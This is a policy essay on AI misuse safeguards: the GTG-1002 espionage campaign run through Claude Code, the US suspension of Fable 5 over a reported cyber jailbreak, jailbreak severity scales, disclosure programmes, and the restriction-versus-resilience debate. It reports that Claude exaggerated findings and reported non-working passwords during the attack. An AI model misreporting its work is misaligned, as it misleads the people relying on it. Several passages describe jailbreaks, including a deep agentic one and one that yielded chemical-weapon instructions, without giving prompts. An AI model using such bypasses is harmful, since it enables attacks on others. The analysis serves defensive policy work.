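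Anthropic addresses this by checking who is asking as well as what they ask. Its verification programme gives life science professionals looser safeguards on several of its other models. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announces a biology access programme developed with the US government for Fable 5's successor. Such programmes could remove much of the burden from established laboratories, but they may do less for students or small companies that have trouble proving their credentials.

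### The rewrite of February 2026

When Anthropic released Opus 4, its policy was not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless protections kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that in the first version of the policy, the company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic thus tolerated some jailbreaks under a commitment to stop if its protections were not good enough.

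Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separated what the company would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. For known biological weapons, Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, with classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. This keeps the safeguards from getting worse, but the risk can still rise if the models or the attackers improve.

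Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that its models will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This standard is better than robustness in one respect, because it concerns the harm and not just how hard a model is to jailbreak. But it has no numerical threshold either, and Anthropic said it expected to meet it continuously but could not guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

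The gap between what Anthropic promised and what it recommends is wider for novel weapons. It recommends protections that even well-funded teams of experts would be unlikely to defeat reliably. It promised only to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of request, and to advise governments on how to detect and respond to the most worrying threats.

Anthropic has made its old promise to pause much narrower. It now commits to delay only for models that could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and mainly when it has a clear lead or its competitors have strong protections. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

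In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) added that a company acting alone might be unable to provide the protections that more capable models would need. It also said that biology had entered a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that better models were available before the trials ended.

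These difficulties are real, and Anthropic kept its existing protections in place. But people who want near-certainty before release would draw the opposite conclusion from the same ambiguity, because Anthropic could not show that going ahead was safe when it gave up a promise to stop.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It must acknowledge a significant risk even if competitors' models already create much of the same danger. This partly addresses the problem that every developer could call its own contribution small. But the policy requires outside review of these reports only in limited circumstances, so Anthropic still largely decides for itself whether its biological safeguards are good enough.

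## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 over one reported jailbreak

Developers have had much more practice dealing with the misuse of AI in cyberattacks than in biology, because attackers regularly use AI models to break into computers. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to spy on organisations in several countries. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and described the case two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

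The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, people spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving work that took Claude one to four hours.

Over the next ten days Anthropic traced the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers and began building systems to spot such attacks earlier.

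The size of the campaign helped expose it. Redwood's monitoring plan relied on attackers having to make many requests, and this group made thousands, at times several per second. Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers down, since it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. Neither advantage is sure to last, because models are improving and a more patient group could spread its requests over months.

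Before Anthropic banned their accounts, the attackers had already copied data and seem to have passed their access on to other teams, so the victims still had to find the intruders and shut them out. Anthropic gave no start date for the campaign, so it is hard to judge how quickly the company noticed. Even so, commercial security is used to this kind of failure, and Claude Code stayed on sale. More cases followed. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, attaches 37 similar labels to Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026.

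### From release to withdrawal in three days

The US government reacted far more strongly in June 2026 to a jailbreak with no confirmed victims. On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had extra classifiers for cybersecurity as well as biology. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software.

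Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, warned senior officials about Fable 5 on Thursday, according to media reports collected in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026, Fortune). Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that the safeguards should have withheld. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or because the government asked for its opinion.

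Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to officials several times before the Commerce Department sent its directive at 5:21pm on Friday. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", including foreigners on its own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

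The government had never used export controls to stop access to an AI model already in wide public use. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the legal basis was uncertain. Export rules cover software and technology that leave the country, but Fable 5's users only sent it questions over the internet. The Commerce Department had said in three earlier opinions that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access. By the end of June, a customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the directive.

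### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, publicly known software flaws, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that if the same standard applied to every company, almost nobody could release a new leading model.

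Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gives a fuller account that is slightly worse for the company. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. But when Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, weaker models found the same flaws, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

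The administration described the events differently. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of discussion. A person familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. Both accounts could be partly true if the two sides disagreed about whether there was anything urgent to fix.

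Semafor, a news site, reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company. The suspicion would fit the directive's stated purpose, which Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) describes as keeping the models from military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries.

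The government did not publish its technical case. Six days after the directive, Rep. Liccardo's office wrote in its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) that the department's action raised important questions for the whole American AI industry. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

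One official told Axios that Anthropic was singled out because no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos. This suggests the government worried less about what Amazon's researchers had obtained than about what someone might obtain next. That concern is reasonable, since a small gap in a safeguard may lead to a larger one. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed none of the model's special abilities. It also said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, had examined the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

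Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It had 126 signatures when SC Media reported on it in *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The signatories argued that defenders needed the model, that comparable help was available elsewhere, and that Chinese models were only months behind. They described models of this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

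That description is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own claim that Mythos 5 is better at this work than any other model and nearly every human expert. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the directive, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier called a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said the letter contradicted itself and pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway.

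The value of the suspension depends on how much danger it removed. Suppose it cost customers and Anthropic $500 million in total, and the danger was a $50 billion cyberattack. The suspension would be worth its cost if it lowered the probability of that attack by more than one percentage point. A government could defend such a decision on fairly weak evidence. But if attackers could get the same help from Haiku 4.5, the suspension would barely change the probability, however large the attack.

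Anthropic has the better case on the public evidence, though most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. The company's comparison also covers only what appeared in Amazon's report, and officials may have known something they did not publish. Some critics suspected that an earlier dispute between the company and the Pentagon was the real cause of the withdrawal, but Sacks denied that it was.

### The repair and its price

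The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June it withdrew the 12 June controls entirely, citing a new evaluation of the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day, after an absence of nearly three weeks.

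By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It says the answers in the remaining cases may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. A determined attacker could probably get one of those answers by trying repeatedly, so how much the answer would help them matters more than whether they can get it.

But the new classifier also interrupts more people during routine programming and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. On a service that handled ten million programming requests a day, each 0.1 percentage point increase in the false alarm rate would affect another 10,000 requests. The interruption is fairly mild, since the service tells the user about the block and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

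That arrangement also makes the security benefit of the repair doubtful. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws, so someone who tried the reported technique after the repair might get much the same result from a different model. If Anthropic's tests were right, the repair mainly reassured the government, though it was more useful if the technique could have done more than the tests showed.

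Anthropic had deliberately made Fable 5's classifiers block many requests that were probably harmless, and called this a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers should then reach only work that the company would have liked to allow. Anthropic says Amazon's jailbreak fell within this margin. The margin is a sensible design, but it makes simple counts of jailbreaks misleading. A developer that blocks more harmless requests will tend to have more jailbreaks, because users have more restrictions to get around.

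Other harms are harder to repair than lost working time. A member of parliament said British hospitals and companies had been using Fable 5. Politicians in several countries concluded that they depended too heavily on American AI. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government. A company has less reason to look for minor weaknesses if reporting one can take its product off the market.

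As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks.

### Was there already a universal jailbreak?

Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and on 30 June it still knew of none. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), seems to contradict this. It cites Anthropic's own model card, which it says reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks that the model carries out largely by itself.

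The two statements are compatible because they describe different properties. Universality is the range of forbidden requests a jailbreak works on, while CNAS uses "depth" for whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task. The institute made its jailbreak deeper, but a deep jailbreak may still work on only a few kinds of request. CNAS does not call this jailbreak universal, though it uses that word for one that the institute took six hours to find in GPT-5.5.

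Anthropic's statement was therefore probably accurate, but less reassuring than it might seem. Anthropic called its cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break, and a government team made substantial progress within hours. Few criminals have that team's skill, though some states do. The word "universal" is also open to interpretation, as it was in Anthropic's January tests.

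In September Anthropic made a different claim about the next version, Fable 5.1, saying it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". If "critical" means the highest of the five levels the company had proposed by then, the claim does not rule out jailbreaks one level below.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In June neither side could cite an agreed measure of how severe a jailbreak was. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. CNAS had proposed similar criteria on 26 June. Each proposal has four axes, three of which roughly match.

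| Question about the jailbreak | Severity scale | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How far does it take an attacker beyond other available tools? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| On how many kinds of task or target does it work? | Breadth | Universality |
| How easily can an attacker obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | – |
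| Does it work in long, largely autonomous tasks? | – | Depth |

The CNAS depth axis would have been useful in the GTG-1002 case, where the danger came from Claude doing hours of work with little supervision. The severity scale covers this only indirectly, by giving a higher score for ease of weaponization when the model does more of the work.

An assessor scores the jailbreak on each axis of the severity scale and adds up the scores. The total gives one of five levels: informational (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) or critical (4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If each step were a factor of five, for example, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

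Two rules modify the total. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is informational whatever its other scores. An assessor can also raise the level but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a new critical flaw in very common software, if nobody could fix the jailbreak soon, or if combining it with another made it more dangerous.

Anthropic illustrates the first rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used software component that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as severe because it gave an attacker something new. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the jailbreak would rate at level zero, because every security scanner already detects it.

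If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was right, Amazon's jailbreak would probably also be rated informational under this rule. A scale drafted largely by Anthropic would then give its lowest rating to the jailbreak that led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's product. That is a good reason to have someone other than Anthropic do the scoring, though it doesn't show that the scale is wrong.

### What the scale borrows from software security

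Software companies receive more reports of flaws than they can fix at once, so they rank the flaws by severity. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which many use, has almost the same five levels, from none to critical. Companies fix critical flaws urgently, but minor ones may wait for the next scheduled update or stay in the product for years. This triage is a large part of how penetrate and patch works.

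The same approach suits most cyber jailbreaks. Developers can expect to keep finding them, and treating each one as an emergency would use up time they need for the serious ones. Governments would also benefit from knowing in advance which findings justify a patch and which justify withdrawing a model. If assessors score a jailbreak too low, the resulting damage will usually be recoverable, though it can be very large, as it was with NotPetya.

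Log4Shell is an easy example, however, because defenders learned about the flaw as well as attackers. They could look for it and install a fix, so it became less dangerous. Capability gain can also fall because attackers get better tools while defences stay the same. Each new jailbreak would then get a low score even as the total danger grew. A safety case that counts only the harm one assistant adds has the same weakness.

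### Would it work for biological weapons?

The axes themselves make sense for biology. A jailbreak that gives expert help with many parts of a weapon, and that anyone can find online, is worse than one that reveals a textbook fact to a few specialists. A developer could use this ranking to decide which biological jailbreak to fix first.

Capability gain would be much harder to measure for a biological jailbreak. Anthropic could give Amazon's tasks to other models, see whether they found the same flaws, and run the exploit code to check that it worked. Nobody can safely or quickly do the equivalent for a pathogen. The 2025 laboratory trial took eight weeks and still left the uplift to novices uncertain. Someone assessing a new biological jailbreak would have to rely on expert opinion, and the assessment would end if they mistakenly scored the capability gain as zero.

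The comparison with existing tools also works differently in biology than in software security. Software flaws are usually patched after they are published, but no one becomes immune to a pathogen because the method for making it is public. A jailbreak can therefore provide little capability gain, because the information it reveals is already widely available, even though that information is as dangerous as ever.

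Because the scale adds the four scores, a secret jailbreak that takes great skill to use gets a lower total than a public one that provides the same help. This is sensible for cybercrime, because total damage tends to grow with the number of attackers. But for biological weapons, one skilled group with a secret jailbreak may be the most dangerous case. The assessor could correct this by raising the level, which the cyber scale allows as an exception, but a biological scale would need the correction as a main rule.

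The planned response would also come too late for a biological weapon. Anthropic says it will begin emergency measures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. Engineers can often restore a grid or a bank afterwards, but for a biological weapon, the developer would need to act when it learned that a jailbreak could provide seriously dangerous help, whether or not anyone had used it.

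### Who should receive the reports?

Amazon's chief executive raised the company's concern with the government in a call, and the affected company learned about the evidence piecemeal. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to set up a standing process instead. They would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, judge its severity and decide what the public should know. The response would match the severity, from a simple patch to identity checks or withdrawal. The government could also strengthen the computer systems attackers were likely to target.

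Such a process could have shown within days whether weaker models gave the same results as Fable 5. People would still disagree about how much risk to accept, and the government would still be judging its own decisions.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) proposes an independent organisation. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. They say people who find jailbreaks often have nowhere to report them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

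Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has collected reports of software flaws since 1988. It tells all the affected companies, gives them time to prepare a fix, and then publishes the flaw. An equivalent for AI would also score each jailbreak on a common standard, pay the finder from a fund the developers provide, and publish the number of jailbreaks and how long repairs took. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to the existing centre.

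This would fix a weakness in how developers handle jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that get their models to help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, but the people who find them have to sign confidentiality agreements that may prevent them from warning other companies. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks doesn't pay, but it doesn't require a confidentiality agreement either. Participants can tell other affected companies, and they can tell the public after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

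Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains this difference better than the severity of the risk does. They would like an equally open programme for weapons. There is a reasonable case for more secrecy about biology, since anyone who learns of a working jailbreak before the repair can keep the answers it produces. But a developer can withhold details from the public and still share them with other developers and governments. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that finders should keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but want them to be able to describe their work in general terms after a repair.

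Publishing a jailbreak after repairing it is somewhat riskier than publishing a repaired flaw in ordinary software. A developer can protect every user of a hosted model at once, without waiting for customers to update, but cannot patch copies that people have downloaded. The jailbreak may still work on those copies, and a clearinghouse would have to check whether it does before deciding how much to publish.

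Google says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work by many kinds of specialists, so it prefers to collect complaints through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those channels and found no way to describe a jailbreak method or learn what happened to a report. They also argue that developers can sometimes use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks, and experiments by Peng and colleagues support this.

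### OpenAI's restrictions on Astra

A developer can also limit who may use the most dangerous functions. According to Mayer Brown, on the day the Commerce Department partly restored Mythos 5, another developer announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request.

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra more selectively in September 2026, after rating it Critical for cyber capability. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

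This resembles Anthropic's division between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it spares most users the disruption of a full withdrawal. But if the public version contains the same abilities as the restricted one, as Fable 5 does, a good enough jailbreak could still release them. The approved testers' accounts also become more valuable, and a group like GTG-1002 would have a strong reason to try to steal one.

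## Resilience or restricted access: the policy dispute

Limits on who may use Mythos 5 or Astra protect the public only until someone offers a comparable model without such limits. A government could try to delay this through nonproliferation, which is restricted access as a general policy. It might license the companies that build powerful models, control the chips they need, or ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Or it could assume that dangerous abilities will spread and focus on resilience.

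Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the world over decades, much as electricity and the internet did. They accept that terrorists will probably find some use for AI, but they object to fighting misuse mainly by controlling the models.

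### Why Kapoor and Narayanan distrust chokepoints

A model often has no information about how its answers will be used. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may use it to sell shoes or to steal passwords. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore think that safeguards inside a model will either block too many honest users or fail to stop determined attackers. They prefer defences outside the model, such as spam filters that catch phishing emails, browsers that block fake websites and operating systems that stop intruders. These defences work whether a person or a machine wrote the email.

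In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) called the essay one of the wisest pieces he had seen about AI, but he was less calm about the risks and asked what would follow if it was wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They took him to support "extraordinary" government action, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous, though they noted that he did not specify which restrictions he wanted.

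Advocates of resilience draw their main evidence from the history of computer security. Early internet worms spread in a way nobody had seen before, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Governments did not respond by restricting computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, built safer browsers and operating systems, and improved their testing and patching. Engineers also wrote and gave away programs that find flaws far faster than any person can. Attackers could use these tools too, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems.

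Nonproliferation, by contrast, depends on a single chokepoint. If a thief copies a powerful model, or somebody finds a much cheaper way to train one, the policy fails at once and society has no other defense ready. Nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly, but it could work because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make and to hide. The methods for building AI, however, are widely known. Kapoor and Narayanan say that rival states can match the best models within months and that open-weight models are only months behind. To keep an ability scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to hosted models, and perhaps what researchers may publish and where they may work. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such a policy to say where they would stop.

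They accept some restrictions. They consider chip export controls a modest step, and think that testing models before release could give defenders useful time. They want stronger justification when a measure responds to harm that hasn't happened, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The directive that took Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 arguably did all three.

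### From software to people

Kapoor and Narayanan say the same analysis applies to biology. Because an attacker needs more than information, a government can intervene at later steps. It can require better screening of DNA orders, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds to find gaps in the safeguards before attackers do.

The comparison with software fails once an attack has begun, because biological defenses take much longer to develop and deliver. A software maker can write a fix in days and copy it to millions of machines. Scientists needed most of a year to produce the first COVID-19 vaccines, and health workers then had to inject each person separately. Tools that find flaws also help defenders less in biology. A company can remove a flaw it finds in its own program, but if an AI system discovered a weakness in human immunity, an attacker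 could exploit it while defenders faced years of research. In their 2025 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that when many products depend on one model, a single flaw exposes them all, as worms once exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows. Human biology presents a similar risk, because people share much of it and can't replace it.

Fixing a flaw quickly doesn't always protect people, as NotPetya's victims found. Hospitals, power grids and schools often run old software that they can't easily take offline, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that they are at real risk.

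But most of the proposed biological measures would work before an attack, so they don't depend on patching people as if they were software. Screening DNA orders is a form of restricted access applied to a physical product. Restricting DNA is sensible because a company has to make and ship it, while anyone with a file can send it anywhere in seconds. But a single careless supplier can defeat the screening.

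Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about weapons is already online and the same defences work in either case. The defences may be the same, but they would have to be better if AI increased the number of capable attackers. If screening stops 95% of serious attempts, an average of one would get through each decade at two attempts a year, and ten at 20 a year. The trials of AI uplift have not settled which rate is closer to the truth.

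### The argument for keeping models out of reach

The fullest case for nonproliferation is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They would let a technology spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and limit it if it favours attackers and the harm could become catastrophic. If it favours attackers but the harm stays local, they call the choice debatable.

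They put biology among the technologies to limit because developing a cure takes longer than releasing a pathogen, which multiplies in the meantime. They say power grids and water systems also favour attackers, because operators may leave flaws unpatched for years and an attacker needs to find only one. They directly disagree with Kapoor and Narayanan, who think automated tools for finding flaws tend to favour defenders. Both could be right about different computers, since such a tool benefits a browser that updates itself every few weeks but may not benefit a water pump running software from a bankrupt company.

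Under the plan, governments would track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, companies would protect their models from theft, and developers would use safeguards to stop misuse of the models they offer. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that keeping models from a rival superpower's spies is implausible. They want protection good enough to stop terrorists, who are more likely than a superpower to use a biological weapon. They also propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skill of an expert virologist. Weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them can run the model and strip out its safeguards, and nobody can recall them once they are public.

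Developers can't withdraw an open release, which is the best reason for treating it differently from a hosted service. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening, so a mistake about its dangers lasted days, but an open-weight model remains available for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

Restricted access and resilience can also reinforce each other. If restrictions halve the number of serious attempts and screening stops four-fifths of the rest, one in ten of the original attempts gets through. Dropping the restrictions would raise that to two in ten, and dropping the screening would raise it to five in ten. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions draw attention away from other defences and concentrate the market in a few companies, so a government that chooses both may end up with less resilience. That seems plausible, but they do not measure the size of the effect.

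### Paying to keep a choice open

Some of the best arguments for early restriction come from work on the environment. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein found the idea that governments should take precautions against any serious risk too broad. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposed a narrower rule, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, when regulators don't know how likely or how large an irreversible harm is, they should be willing to pay for an "option", the ability to prevent the harm once they know more.

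The value of such an option can be large even when ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours going ahead. For example, releasing a model's weights might bring benefits worth $10 billion, with a 10% chance that the model is dangerous and would cause $50 billion of harm. Releasing it now would be worth $10 billion − $5 billion, or $5 billion on average. If waiting a year would sacrifice $1 billion of the benefits but reveal for certain whether the model was dangerous, the developer could then release it only if it was safe. The average value of waiting would be 0.9 × $9 billion, or $8.1 billion, which is $3.1 billion more than that of immediate release.

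The result depends on the developer learning something during the year of study. If the study settled nothing and the developer released the model anyway, the average value would be $4 billion, which is worse than releasing it at once. Uplift trials have lagged behind new models, so this is a serious practical problem for them. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes the price of the option as a premium for keeping flexibility "while new information is acquired", so a delay without a plan for getting that information doesn't fit the principle.

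The principle also needs a way to decide which irreversible losses matter because, as Sunstein (2008) notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, time runs in one direction and any loss is irreversible in a sense. He recognises that precautions can cause irreversible losses too. If restrictions on AI delay a drug by a year, the deaths of patients who needed it that year are irreversible. A regulator would have to count those deaths in the $1 billion cost of waiting. In the example, waiting stops being worthwhile once it sacrifices more than about $4.4 billion of the benefits.

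Sunstein's separate Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle applies to harms because of their size, whether or not further learning is likely. It calls for special precautions against the worst cases, partly because people tend to neglect very bad outcomes that are very unlikely. It doesn't specify how much to spend on those precautions.

### When the worst cases dominate the average

The economist Martin Weitzman gave a reason why that amount might be very large. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) applies the argument to climate change, but he meant it to cover any catastrophe whose probability is tiny and unknown. He quotes the judge Richard Posner, who gives bioterrorism as an example of such a risk.

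The argument depends on how quickly events become rarer as they get bigger. The columns of the table below show three invented cases, which differ in how much rarer an event becomes when its death toll is ten times larger. In each case, an event that kills 1,000 people has a 10% chance of happening in a given year, so it contributes 100 expected deaths per year.

| Deaths in the event | 100 times rarer | 10 times rarer | 5 times rarer |
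|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 100 | 400 |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 100 | 800 |
| 10 million | 0.01 | 100 | 1,600 |
| Expected deaths per year | about 111 | 500 | 3,100 |

When large events are 100 times rarer, a planner can ignore everything below the second row and get almost the right total. But when they are only five times rarer, the total depends mostly on events that nobody has seen. The bottom row contributes more than all the others combined, and a further row, for 100 million deaths, would add another 3,200 and more than double the total.

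Cyber losses seem to have a fat tail, which Weitzman defines as a probability of extreme outcomes that falls more slowly than exponentially. If the probability of a loss greater than x falls in proportion to x^(−α), the expected loss is finite when α is above 1 and infinite when α is 1 or less. The three columns correspond to α = 2, α = 1 and α of about 0.7. If the columns continued forever, all three would have fat tails, but only the second and third would have infinite expected losses.

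Weitzman's more basic argument is that uncertainty about how much a quantity varies raises the probability an observer should assign to extreme values. If a quantity follows a bell curve whose average and spread are known exactly, a reading more than five standard deviations above the average has about one chance in 3.5 million. If the observer knows the average but has to estimate the spread from only ten past readings, with no other information about it, the chance rises to about one in 3,700. The quantity hasn't changed, but the observer has to allow for the possibility that it varies much more than those ten readings suggest.

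He then added risk aversion, the idea that losing a dollar hurts more when one has fewer dollars left. In his model, the pain of a further loss grows without limit as people approach having nothing. Combined with a fat tail, this makes the expected loss from catastrophe infinite, a result he named the dismal theorem. To get a usable answer, he had to limit how bad the end of civilisation would be, and the conclusion depends heavily on that limit, which nobody knows how to set.

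William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem needs special conditions. He agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal, but found that the theorem does not apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. The distribution's tail has to be fat enough, and people have to be averse enough to extreme losses. If either condition fails, the expected loss is finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works again, at least in principle.

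Deaths from a pandemic can't exceed the number of people alive, so the total in the table would eventually stop growing. The expected loss is therefore finite, but most of it is still at the bottom of the right-hand column. Weitzman later put less weight on the theorem, writing that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind it than to its technical form (Weitzman 2011).

Research can also reduce the estimated probability of extreme outcomes. In 2009 Weitzman used figures he called "unbelievably crude": a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. Climate scientists have since narrowed the likely range considerably. Better laboratory trials might also narrow estimates of AI uplift, though they would provide little evidence about how far an engineered disease could spread.

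### What to do when nobody knows the odds

Kapoor and Narayanan reject basing AI policy on estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from millions of past ones, and poker players can calculate their odds from the deck, but AI catastrophes have neither a record nor a precise model. Forecasters' estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. Kapoor and Narayanan think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of estimates that reasonable people can reject. They prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, whichever forecast is right.

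Weitzman draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same ignorance of the odds, because in his model it increases the expected loss. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid AI progress, makes a related objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It notes that in early March 2020 some people dismissed the new coronavirus because predicting a global pandemic still required unproven assumptions. The group argues that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as if one were sure of safety.

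The objection was mainly about AI systems escaping human control, but it applies equally well to misuse. The group says less about misuse itself. It agrees that ordinary defences such as spam filters may be enough while AI remains weak, but expects the comparison with phishing to fail once an adversary is far more capable. Neither point shows that a restriction would do more good than harm. Stockpiling masks, which Kapoor and Narayanan would support, would also have been a good response to the uncertainty of March 2020.

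### The ruin argument

In 2014 Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk, and four colleagues argued that cost-benefit analysis doesn't work for dangers that could cause ruin, meaning a loss from which recovery is impossible.

A gambler who stakes all his money on every round of a bet, with a 99% chance of doubling it and a 1% chance of losing it all, nearly doubles his expected wealth each round. If he went by averages, he would keep playing forever. But his chance of having any money left after 500 rounds is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The average is enormous because a few very lucky gamblers win so much, while everyone else goes bankrupt. Taleb and his colleagues concluded that a society should refuse such bets however good the average looks, because it has to live through all the rounds in order.

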